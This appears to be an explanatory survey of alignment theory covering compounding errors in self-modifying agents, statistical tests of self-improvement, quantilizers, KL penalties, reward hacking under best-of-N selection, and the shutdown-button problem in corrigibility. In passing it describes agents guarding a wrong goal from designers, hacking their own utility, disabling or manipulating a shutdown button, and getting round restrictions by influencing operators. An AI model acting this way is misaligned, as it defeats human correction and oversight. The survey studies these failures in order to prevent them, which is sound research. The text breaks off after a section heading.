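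Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction instead. But UDT acts on its early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They conjecture that some extra conditions on those beliefs would make a more realistic tiling theorem possible, though they would still consider it "woefully unrealistic".

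## How small mistakes grow when an agent can modify itself

An agent may judge most modifications correctly even if it is not quite certain of its own reasoning. Suppose each modification independently has a 0.001 chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance that 1,000 modifications introduce none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 10,000 modifications, it is less than 1 in 20,000. To have a 99% chance of making 1,000 modifications without a serious fault, the agent would have to keep the risk of each one to about 1 in 100,000.

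An agent's modifications are rarely independent, because they share causes of failure. Suppose the only danger is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the part of the agent that judges modifications is flawed. Then the chance that 1,000 modifications are all good is still at least 0.999. This is one attraction of approving modifications by proof, because every proof relies on the same axioms and checker, so the agent takes that risk only once. The risk may also fall as the agent improves. If the first modification fails with probability 0.01, the next with probability 0.001, and so on, the total risk never reaches 0.012.

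Later modifications can also repair earlier faults. If each modification breaks a working agent with probability 0.001 and repairs a broken one with probability 0.1, then in the long run the agent is broken only about 1% of the time. But a fault in the part that evaluates modifications may make the agent reject the repair and accept more faults. So whether small mistakes grow depends on how they affect the agent's choice of its next version.

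### An agent that makes no mistakes

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself. At each step in their model, the agent picks an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, utility counts for 10% less with each step of delay.

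The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent's utility function and beliefs concern what it does and observes, not which code it is running.
- The agent takes into account that a new policy will change its later actions.
- It judges those later actions by its present utility function.
- Its first policy is optimal by this standard.

Adopting a policy that would act worse at the next step lowers the agent's expected utility now, so an optimal agent doesn't choose it. The next policy is therefore as good as the first, and the same argument applies to the policy after that. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but never in a way that lowers its expected utility.

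Everitt and colleagues also show what happens without the second and third assumptions. An agent that expects to keep its current policy whatever it does to its code is indifferent between harmless and ruinous rewrites, and may damage itself by accident. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will then have has an incentive to change that function. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 for every outcome, and after using it the program no longer needs to win. A program that judged the future by its current utility function would reject the change, because its later self would play worse chess.

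An agent that meets all four assumptions will protect its goal from its designers even if the goal is wrong, as with the agent mistakenly built to make pills. It may also drop a habit of exploring, because by its own estimate exploring usually lowers expected utility.

### Four kinds of imperfect agent

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but allowed the agent to be slightly wrong. They considered four kinds of error, the first three of size ε:

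- **Suboptimal choice.** The agent's choice, including its choice of the next policy, has an expected value within ε of the best available.
- **Wrong utility.** The agent's score for each step is off by at most ε.
- **Wrong beliefs.** The agent's probability for any set of possible next observations is off by at most ε.
- **Wrong discounting.** The agent gives the future less weight than it should.

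An agent with one of the last three errors chooses perfectly given what it knows, so these are errors of knowledge. To see whether the damage grows, Tětek and colleagues take a later step *t* and compare the value the agent could still attain from there with the value it will actually get. They count this value afresh from step *t*, so earlier discounting doesn't shrink it. The largest possible losses are:

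- suboptimal choice: min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))
- wrong utility: 2ε / (1 − γ)
- wrong beliefs: 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

Only the formula for suboptimal choice contains *t*. An agent can attain at most 1 / (1 − γ), by earning 1 at every step.

Suppose the error is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, so that the most an agent can attain is 10. An agent with the wrong utility function loses at most 0.2, and one with wrong beliefs loses at most about 1.65, however long it has been modifying itself. The possible loss from suboptimal choice starts at only 0.01 but doubles about every seven steps. It passes 0.2 at step 30 and 1.65 at step 50, and reaches the full 10 by step 67.

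### Why errors of choice grow

The proof for suboptimal choice works backwards from the later loss:

1. At step 1, the agent's choices are within ε of the best, as valued at step 1.
2. Suppose that from step *t* onwards it will lose δ, as valued at step *t*.
3. Valued at step 1, that loss is only γᵗ⁻¹δ, because the agent discounts it *t* − 1 times.
4. So γᵗ⁻¹δ can be at most ε, which means that δ can be as large as ε / γᵗ⁻¹.

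An agent with these numbers could work perfectly for 66 steps, earning 1 each time, and then switch to a version of itself that earns nothing forever. The plan counts as near-optimal because the loss is just under 0.01 when valued at step 1, even though from step 67 onward the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned.

An agent with wrong utility or wrong beliefs can't drift in this way:

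1. The agent chooses perfectly by its own standard, so by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, every later version is also optimal by that standard.
2. The standard itself never changes, so it is no further from the truth at step 1,000 than at step 1.
3. As with any choice based on estimates that are off by a limited margin, the agent loses at most twice that margin, at any step.

When the agent's utility function is wrong, the margin is ε at each step, or ε / (1 − γ) in total. Suppose one action is really worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent scores both at 0.99. It may take the worse action every time, losing 0.02 per step and 0.2 in total. It will never choose a version of itself that does worse than this, because it would recognise the further loss.

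When an agent has wrong beliefs, errors build up within a single forecast. If each step can be wrong with probability 0.01, the chance of an error within *t* steps is up to 1 − 0.99ᵗ, as with independent failures. But each new version of the agent forecasts with the same beliefs, so later versions' forecasts are no worse.

Tětek and colleagues contrast the growing loss with that of an agent that cannot modify itself, whose loss stays at ε. This contrast comes partly from their assumptions. They assume the fixed agent is within ε of the best at every step, but require the self-modifying agent to meet that standard only at the start. A fixed program written to work for 66 steps and then idle would also meet the standard at the start. Self-modification adds a way for the agent to replace whatever made its early choices good. If every version had to be near-optimal when valued at its own step,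 the loss would stay at 0.01.

### How much depends on discounting

In slides for a 2021 workshop, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit". Line 3 of the proof shows that a loss grows as it gets nearer only because the agent gave it so little weight from a distance. With no discounting and a fixed end date, a later loss would count in full at step 1, so it could never exceed ε. However, the agent would then have to come within 0.01 of the best total over its whole life, which is much harder.

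Valued at step 1, the loss never exceeds 0.01, so someone who really cares as little about step 67 as the agent does has no reason to object. The growth matters to people who want the agent to keep working well and who added discounting only to make its calculations manageable. Tětek and colleagues expect that this would usually be the reason for discounting.

Designers could move the discount factor closer to 1. This slows the growth of choice errors but makes errors of belief much more expensive, as the formulas show for an error of 0.01:

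| | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Most the agent can attain | 10 | 100 |
| Limit on loss from wrong utility, any step | 0.2 | 2 |
| Limit on loss from wrong beliefs, any step | 1.65 | 99.5 |
| Limit on loss from suboptimal choice, step 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Limit on loss from suboptimal choice, step 67 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Limit on loss from suboptimal choice, step 918 | 10 | 100 |

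The figure of 99.5 may overstate the danger by up to a factor of two, but the true worst case is still severe. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until something breaks, and nothing afterwards. One action never breaks anything and the other breaks something 2% of the time, but the agent thinks both carry a 1% risk. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about 1.5 of a possible 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 66 of a possible 100 with a factor of 0.99.

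Using the wrong discount factor is an error of knowledge that doesn't compound, but it can do more harm than an error of choice that does, if the agent's first decision is important enough. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can choose a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. With a factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. With the right factor, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

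### Worst cases and typical cases

These formulas give the most an agent could lose. For errors of knowledge, Tětek and colleagues also worked out examples in which each error is equally likely to go either way. With a discount factor of 0.9 and errors of 0.01, random errors in the utility function lose the agent 0.05 on average in their example, compared with 0.2 in the worst case. For random errors of belief, their formula gives about 0.11, compared with 1.65. They did no such calculation for errors of choice, so we can't tell from the model how fast those errors typically grow. They suspect that growth would be similar in a range of realistic models, and list a full probabilistic analysis as future work.

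The formula for suboptimal choice can understate the danger because it limits only the average loss over everything the agent might observe. Suppose one observation in a thousand makes the agent switch at once to a version that earns nothing, so that ruin comes at step 2 instead of step 67. The loss in that case is 9, as valued at step 1, but the average loss is only 0.009, so the agent still counts as near-optimal.

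The model also lets the agent make any modification at any time. An agent with less control over its own code can't exceed the same limits and may stay well below them. Tětek and colleagues doubt that restricting this control would work for long, since an agent in a complicated world could get around the restrictions by exploiting bugs or influencing its operators. They leave open whether an agent that knew it was error-prone would be more reluctant to modify itself. Knowing this might not help, because the agent would use the same faulty judgement to decide what to do about it.

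Finally, nobody in the model corrects the agent from outside. A correction at step 40 could stop the growth while the possible loss was still below 1, if the agent accepted it. The position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that acceptance may not be enough, because an agent that can freely change how it learns may reach a state in which a limited amount of feedback no longer changes its behaviour in new situations.

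### Testing each modification

Later researchers have studied agents that test each modification before adopting it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The current and modified versions of the agent attempt the same sample of tasks, and the agent adopts the modification only if the modified version does better by more than luck could plausibly explain.

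A fixed 5% risk of error per test would add up over many tests. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total risk for the agent's whole life and spend less of it each time. With a total of 0.05, one of their schedules allows test number *k* a risk of

0.05 / [*k*(*k* + 1)].

The allowed risk of error is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These risks add up to no more than 5%, however many tests there are. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate risks, even if the errors aren't independent. So with probability at least 95%, every modification the agent ever adopts is a real improvement in its average score on the chosen tasks.

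This guarantee requires more computing time and makes the agent miss some improvements. In one experiment, programs adjusted the settings of a numerical method over 40 rounds. When they relied on a quick screening test, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. No runs did so with the shrinking risk schedule, but it took about nine times as many evaluations. A constant 5% risk per test also produced no errors in this experiment and used less computation. In simulations with noisier tests, the shrinking schedule made fewer errors than the constant risk but ended with lower scores. By the tenth test, the shrinking schedule would detect a modest improvement only 4.6% of the time, compared with 28.7% at a constant 5%.

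The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot alter the test, the test data or the record of how much of its allowed risk it has used. Wu and colleagues therefore don't allow the unlimited self-modification that Tětek and colleagues assumed. The agent may rewrite the parts of itself that the test measures, but not the part that judges the rewrites, where a fault could prevent its own repair.

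In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) provide some evidence about typical cases. They studied language-model agents that revise their own prompts, tools and procedures while the model stays fixed. When an agent adopted any revision that scored higher on a validation sample, on average 45.59% of the adopted revisions were not real improvements. A statistical test that limits the share of harmful revisions, rather than the chance of ever adopting one, cut this figure to 2.78%.

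Nearly half of the adopted revisions were no improvement, but the agents did not collapse, and nothing like the exponential worst case appeared. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged about 5 percentage points under the careless rule, compared with 0.05 under the statistical test. One likely reason the agents avoided collapse is that each revision had to score well when it was adopted, so the agent couldn't trade a small gain now for ruin later.

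In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that improvements can accumulate even when each modification depends on the ones before it. Their rule accepts a modification only if the gain on tasks the agent used to fail is larger than the possible loss on tasks it used to complete, after allowing for measurement error. If the total risk of error over all steps is limited, the guaranteed gains add up with high probability.

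This rule can't confirm further gains when the agent is nearly as good as it can be, because the gains left are too small. Suppose the agent fails 5% of its tasks, the rule allows an average change of 0.02 on the rest, and measurement errors add up to 0.03. The rule then stops confirming gains once the agent's average score reaches about 0.95 out of 1. Cai and colleagues can raise this limit by measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest loss allowed, but confirming smaller gains can require more and more testing.

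### When the test is wrong

A statistical test protects the agent from bad luck in sampling, but it may still measure the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no automatic test can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any test that always finishes, someone can write a modification that runs the test on itself, then works badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the test doesn't remove the problem. Running each modification for only a limited time blocks this trick, because the modification can't finish running the whole test in that time. But the test then ignores anything that happens after the limit.

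Moser and colleagues construct a series of modifications that exploits this gap without any intention to deceive. Suppose an agent can solve all 20 tasks, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each modification makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another. This raises the tested score by one, so the modification passes. After ten modifications, the tested score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 20 to 10.

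The error of knowledge here is a wrong measure, and its size limits the total loss even though the loss grows with every modification. The tested score never falls, so the true score can fall by at most twice the largest gap between the two, just as an agent with a slightly wrong utility function loses at most twice its margin of error. If the test had always been within one task of the truth, no series of accepted modifications, however long, could have lowered the true score by more than two tasks. Here the gap was 20 tasks at the start, so the true score could fall much further.

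A longer time limit would reveal the loss, because slow successes would then count. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a quick test for each modification and occasionally one with a longer time limit. They don't know how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted its modifications to the schedule of the longer tests.

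## Quantilizers: limiting the harm from a wrong utility estimate

An agent with a slightly wrong utility function loses at most twice the function's margin of error, but only if that margin holds for every action. If the scores are nearly right for almost all actions but very wrong for a few strange ones, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can lose any amount. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that limits this loss even when nobody knows which scores are wrong.

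### Why the highest score is often a mistake

Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 plans that are each worth 10, and its scores have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it will expect about 13.2 on average but get 10, because it has picked the plan it overestimates the most. With only ten plans, the highest score would be about 11.5 on average, so a wider search leads to larger errors.

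This does no harm while the plans are equally good. But if we add a plan that is really worth −1,000 but scores 20 because the designers left something out of the utility function, the agent will pick it every time. Someone who picked plans at random would choose it only about once in a thousand tries, and someone who checked 50 randomly chosen scores would have a 95% chance of missing it.

Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms. First, the highest score may be partly luck. Second, the agent may raise the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Third, it may reach unusual situations where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Fourth, something may deliberately manipulate the measure. These problems appear roughly in this order as optimization gets stronger,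 so a test of a weak agent may not reveal the later ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of maximizing a score depends heavily on how common very large errors are. If these errors are not especially rare, they can account for most of the highest scores, and raising the score can then make the true result worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this the strong form of the law. In the weak form, the true result stays below its maximum.

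Ignoring the score entirely would discard the accurate information in it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for an abstract model, that a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. The same objective becomes useful if the designers limit the agent's capabilities enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also argues for a principled limit on optimization, partly because training never produces a system that exactly satisfies even its stated objective.

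### How a quantilizer chooses

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, presented the quantilizer as "an error-tolerant framework for software agents". The fault it deals with is a design fault, a wrong goal, but the agent's own way of choosing limits the damage without any human correction. The agent follows four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability and which the designers think is safe on average. The probabilities might reflect how likely a person is to take each action.
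2. Rank the actions by estimated utility.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Here is the calculation for five actions and q = 0.1:

| Action | Score | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
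| D | 8 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| E | 9 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The top tenth consists of all of E and D, which have a combined probability of 0.05, and another 0.05 from C. Dividing these probabilities by 0.1 makes them add up to 1. If several actions tie at the cut-off, they share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

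The average score is 4.46 for the base distribution, 7.6 for the quantilizer and 9 for a maximizer. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it tends toward picking the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under the base distribution.

An older proposal was to accept any action that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues point out that if a clever system has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible. That plan meets the requirement, so the system would accept it. A quantilizer would rarely choose it, provided that such plans are rare enough in the base distribution.

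### The bound on expected cost

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of taking it. Let c(a) be the amount by which the action's true value falls short of its score. The agent doesn't know c, but c is never negative.

1. The quantilizer divides base probabilities by q or sets them to less, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.
2. Since c(a) is not negative, Q(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q.
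3. Adding this up over all actions gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q.

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs are and wherever they fall.

Suppose one action does 1,000 units of harm and has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution, and no other action does any harm. The expected harm of sampling from the base distribution is 0.001 units. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes the harmful action with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, so its expected harm is at most 0.1 units. A maximizer that overrates the action enough to rank it first always takes it and does 1,000 units of harm each time.

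To see how to choose q, suppose also that actions from the base distribution score 5 on average, and that the quantilizer's average score rises by 1 whenever q falls by a factor of ten. Its guaranteed value is the average score minus the largest possible expected cost:

| q | Average score | Largest expected cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.001 | 4.999 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.01 | 5.99 |
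| 0.01 | 7 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 0.000001 | 11 | 1,000 | −989 |

As a designer lowers q, the average score keeps rising even after the guarantee has become too weak to be useful. *Embedded Agency* warns about this because the designer sees performance improve until a failure that may be sudden. At q = 0.0001, the agent may take the harmful action once in a hundred choices, and at that rate there is a 60% chance that it never appears in 50 trials. To set q well, the designer needs a good estimate of the base distribution's expected cost.

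### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer maximizes expected score among all strategies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost for every possible cost function.

1. Suppose a strategy takes some action with more than 1/q times its base probability.
2. Put all the cost on that action. The strategy's expected cost is then more than 1/q times the base cost.
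3. So a strategy with the guarantee must keep every action at or below 1/q times its base probability.
4. Under these limits, the way to get the highest score is to give the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is what a quantilizer does.

The optimality theorem adds to the bound by showing that no equally safe rule is more useful when designers know only that costs are never negative and that the base distribution's expected cost is small. Designers who know more can do better. For example, if they knew that the worst errors were all at the very top of the ranking, they could exclude the top-ranked actions.

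Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, uses the theorem to criticise agents that maximise a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour. Such an agent usually chooses a single action. If that action has a base probability of one in a million, the agent takes it a million times as often as it would occur under the base distribution, and that action may carry all the hidden harm.

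### Errors in the base distribution

A quantilizer tolerates errors of any size in its scores, as long as harmful actions are rare under the base distribution. It is not protected against errors in the base distribution. Suppose the designers think the harmful action has a probability of one in a million, but the model they trained to imitate people gives it one in a thousand. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer may take it 10% of the time, and the expected harm is then 100 instead of 0.1.

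Developers of language models have used a related safeguard, training a model to earn reward but penalising it for straying from a base model that predicts human text. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. To calculate it, one divides the probability the trained model gives each action by the probability the base model gives it, then averages the logarithm of this ratio over the actions the trained model takes.

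A limit on this average is weaker than the quantilizer's limit on each action. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a ratio of about 6.6 bits. If only the average had to stay within 6.6 bits, an agent could take the one-in-a-million action 38% of the time and stay close to the base distribution otherwise. Its expected cost would be about 380, compared with 0.1 for the quantilizer.

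Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a further problem when the base model is a learned imitation of people the designers trust. If a person would never take some action but the imitation gives it a 0.1% chance, an agent that also takes it 0.1% of the time doesn't diverge from the imitation at all, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

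Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, with shorter programs counting as simpler hypotheses:

1. Take any program that describes how the trusted people behave.
2. A slightly longer program behaves the same way until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues high reward.
3. The two programs fit the past equally well, so the imitator must give the longer one a share that depends only on its extra length.
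4. Once the event happens, an agent can pursue high reward while straying from the imitator by no more bits than that extra length.

The result holds even if the people are entirely safe. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

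They also trained a language model with such a penalty, using Mixtral-8x7B as the base model. The base model seldom gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the trained model exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they could not test it because no practical version exists.

If the extra length in the theorem were 100 bits, one choice by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would be far too limited to exploit it, because each choice allows only about 6.6 bits of selection. Sixteen separate choices would together allow about 106 bits.

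### Many choices in a row

The bound covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes *n* separate choices, each can multiply the probability of an action by 1/q, so a particular sequence can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. With q = 0.01, a sequence of three choices can become a million times as likely.

In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and all numbers are equally likely under the base distribution. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.125, both numbers are always above 0.875. Under the base distribution, this happens with probability 1/64, so if only such pairs cause harm, the expected harm is 64 times as high. If the agent instead quantilizes the pair of numbers with the same q, it samples from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the expected harm is 8 times as high.

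If the total cost is the sum of the costs of each choice, the factor stays at 1/q however many choices there are. Taylor warns against assuming that costs add up this way. She imagines an agent that buys or sells one share every minute, with both options equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The agent could write a dangerous AI this way, even though no single trade was more than twice as likely as under the base distribution.

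The agent could avoid this by quantilizing once, over whole plans for its lifetime. But the factor of 1/q would then apply to all its decisions together rather than to each one separately, so the agent may do little better than the base distribution.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, developed a compromise for an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state has an unknown penalty, and penalties add up over time. Her agent gives up some reward to keep low the largest ratio between how often it visits a state and how often a reference policy does. A computer can find the best such policy efficiently, and with ordinary discounting the agent needs to know only its current state. This would prevent the trading disaster if the states included the contents of the other computer's file, but not if they recorded only the latest trade.

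*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also studies quantilizing agents that learn from rewards. It leaves open how such an agent could adjust its own cut-off as it learns.

### When imitation has the better guarantee

Line 2 of the proof requires that costs are never negative, so no action can be better than its score. Carey examined what happens without this assumption. He still assumes that unscored effects lower the base distribution's value by at most some amount *k* on average, and he finds the best guarantee in three cases:

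- If unscored benefits have an upper limit but unscored harms do not, a quantilizer has the best guarantee.
- If unscored harms have an upper limit but benefits do not, either maximizing or plain imitation is best.
- If neither has a limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

In the last case, suppose two ordinary actions are equally likely, and that one has an unnoticed harm of a million and the other an unnoticed benefit of a million. An imitator takes each equally often, so the effects cancel out on average. An agent that takes the harmful action 51% of the time and the other 49% loses 20,000 on average, and this loss grows without limit as the two effects get larger.

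Even small unscored benefits greatly weaken the quantilizer's guarantee. If they can be as large as 1, the guarantee at q = 0.01 falls by 99, because benefits spread over 99% of ordinary actions could offset a large harm in the remaining 1%. Taylor raised a similar worry about the long-run effects of everyday actions, which may be enormously good or bad. A quantilizer might keep most of the harm and lose the benefit that balanced it.

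When unscored harm has a limit, the choice between maximizing and imitating the base distribution depends on how large that limit is. Suppose the highest score is 10 and the base distribution is worth about 5. If unscored harm can't exceed 3, a maximizer gets at least 7, so maximizing is better. If the harm can reach 8, a maximizer is guaranteed only 2, so imitation is better.

Imitation can also have a better guarantee than a quantilizer when costs are never negative. If the base cost in the table of guarantees above were 1 instead of 0.001, imitation would guarantee 4, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would guarantee −4.

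Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games with misleading scores, training them on records of people playing. The maximizers all found ways to score highly while playing badly. In one game, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over maximizing, but don't confirm the theory's prediction of where quantilizing should work best.

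### Is the gain worth the price?

Stuart Armstrong described how a quantilizer can fail even when its score is reasonable. If q is too large, most of the actions the quantilizer may choose are mediocre, and if q is too small, they are all dangerous. If every high-scoring action is dangerous, no value of q helps, and the designers need a better score.

Armstrong suggested choosing among actions whose scores are within a few percent of the highest. This avoids mediocre actions but makes it easier for dangerous ones to dominate. He also suggested setting a task that has a safe solution with nearly the highest possible score, such as making one paper clip with the necessary tools close at hand. The agent would then probably have many similar safe solutions to choose from. The designers would have to be right that a safe solution exists.

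A more sweeping objection is that a quantilizer is roughly a perfect maximizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.01 this is 6.6 bits, and for one in a million it is about 20. The argument works in both directions:

1. Suppose the base distribution gives a strategy that takes *n* bits to write down a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. Then a quantilizer with q at about that level does at least as well as the best *n*-bit strategy.
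2. Conversely, use a fixed random-number generator to list strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one in every 1/q of them is in the top fraction q, so a maximizer can specify a good one by its position in the list, using about log₂(1/q) bits.

The critic concluded from this argument that quantilizers fail, since MIRI's researchers had already judged that restricting an AI's output was not a satisfactory way to control it. But line 1 of the argument depends on a base distribution that favours short strategies, including short dangerous programs. If the base distribution instead describes human behaviour, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 resembles a human imitator with two bits of its random seed chosen by a superintelligence. If the imitation is good, that is much safer than letting the superintelligence send two bits of its own for any purpose.

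A quantilizer gets little optimization for the computing power it uses. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers building one by drawing about 1/q samples from a language model and returning the best. A thousand samples give only about 10 bits of optimization, and a million give about 20. The post argues that a larger model would probably be a better use of the computing power, and that any gain in ability brings a matching loss of safety. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from, and thought the greater danger was that the model's training data might not be safe.

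Sampling becomes impractical when q is very small. The designers would then have to train a system to find rare actions directly, without knowing the harm it should avoid. One suggestion is to also train a second system that bets on whether each action came from the first system or from the base distribution. In a 2026 exchange in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant still called training quantilizers an open problem.

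*Embedded Agency* observes that a quantilizer also has no special reason to build successors that are quantilizers, so the design probably does not tile. MIRI hoped that handing decisions to a maximizer would be too unusual under the base distribution for a quantilizer to choose it. This seems doubtful if the distribution describes the actions of programmers, who often write and run programs that maximize something.

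### Softer selection in recent experiments

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N samples and takes the highest-scoring one, has a guarantee much like the quantilizer's. An action can be chosen only if it is among the samples, and the chance of this is at most N times its base probability. The expected harm is therefore at most N times the expected harm from a single sample. Researchers use best-of-N to improve the output of trained models, and their experiments show what happens as N grows and this limit loosens.

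*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses cases where the true reward rises with the number of samples, N, up to a threshold and then falls. It also studies a softer rule that picks a sample at random but favours those with higher scores.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this rule on models that turn images and instructions into a robot's actions. As N, the number of candidate actions, grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. With 75 candidates, the softer rule helped only modestly, and no single degree of softness was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

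*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested up to 512 samples from a small language model and found that lowering the scores of unfamiliar outputs resisted decline better than softer selection did. Adding softer selection to this pessimistic method made little further difference. The result is compatible with Taylor's optimality theorem, which applies when designers know nothing about which outputs are harmful. Here they had a clue, because a learned score is more likely to be wrong about outputs unlike its training data.

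Designers can also try to repair the score. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers an automatic judge whose scores match experts' on typical outputs but are too high on a few rare ones. Asking experts to label the model's usual outputs rarely uncovers these errors. In experiments on clinical note writing and flattery, correcting the judge with such labels did not stop the trained model from exploiting the judge's errors. Envelope sampling, a different way of choosing which outputs to label, reduced the problem.

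## Corrigibility: an agent that treats itself as possibly flawed

A quantilizer limits the harm from a wrong goal, but the goal stays wrong. A corrigible agent lets people correct the goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set four requirements for such an agent. It must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it builds other agents or changes itself. Nobody could write down a goal that leads to all of this, so they studied the much simpler case of an agent with an off button.

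### The shutdown problem

In their model the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may be wrong, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent has reason to:

1. shut down if someone presses the button;
2. not prevent the press;
3. not cause the press;
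4. build only agents that also obey the button;
5. otherwise maximise U_N.

The simplest combination gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects 10 from normal operation, the chance of a press is one half, and disabling the button lowers the total by 1. If the reward for shutting down is 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent disables it. If the reward is 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15, but the agent can get 20 by pressing it. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

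With these numbers, any reward between 8 and 10 keeps the agent away from the button. But if disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by only 0.01, the reward has to be between 9.98 and 10. A capable agent may find ways to interfere that lose it very little utility. The value of normal operation also changes over time. For example, an agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown.

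Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making an AI indifferent to whether a person with a detonator destroys it. Soares and colleagues use a version of this that adjusts the reward automatically. If the agent's first action is *a* and someone then presses the button, the agent receives U_S + f(*a*), where

f(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed; *a*] − E[U_S | pressed; *a*].

Suppose U_S is 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. Then f is 10 − 1 = 9. After a press, the agent gets 10 for shutting down and 9 for carrying on, so it shuts down. Beforehand, it expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If disabling the button would use up 1 unit of utility, the agent would expect 9 from doing so, so it leaves the button alone.

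### Where indifference breaks down

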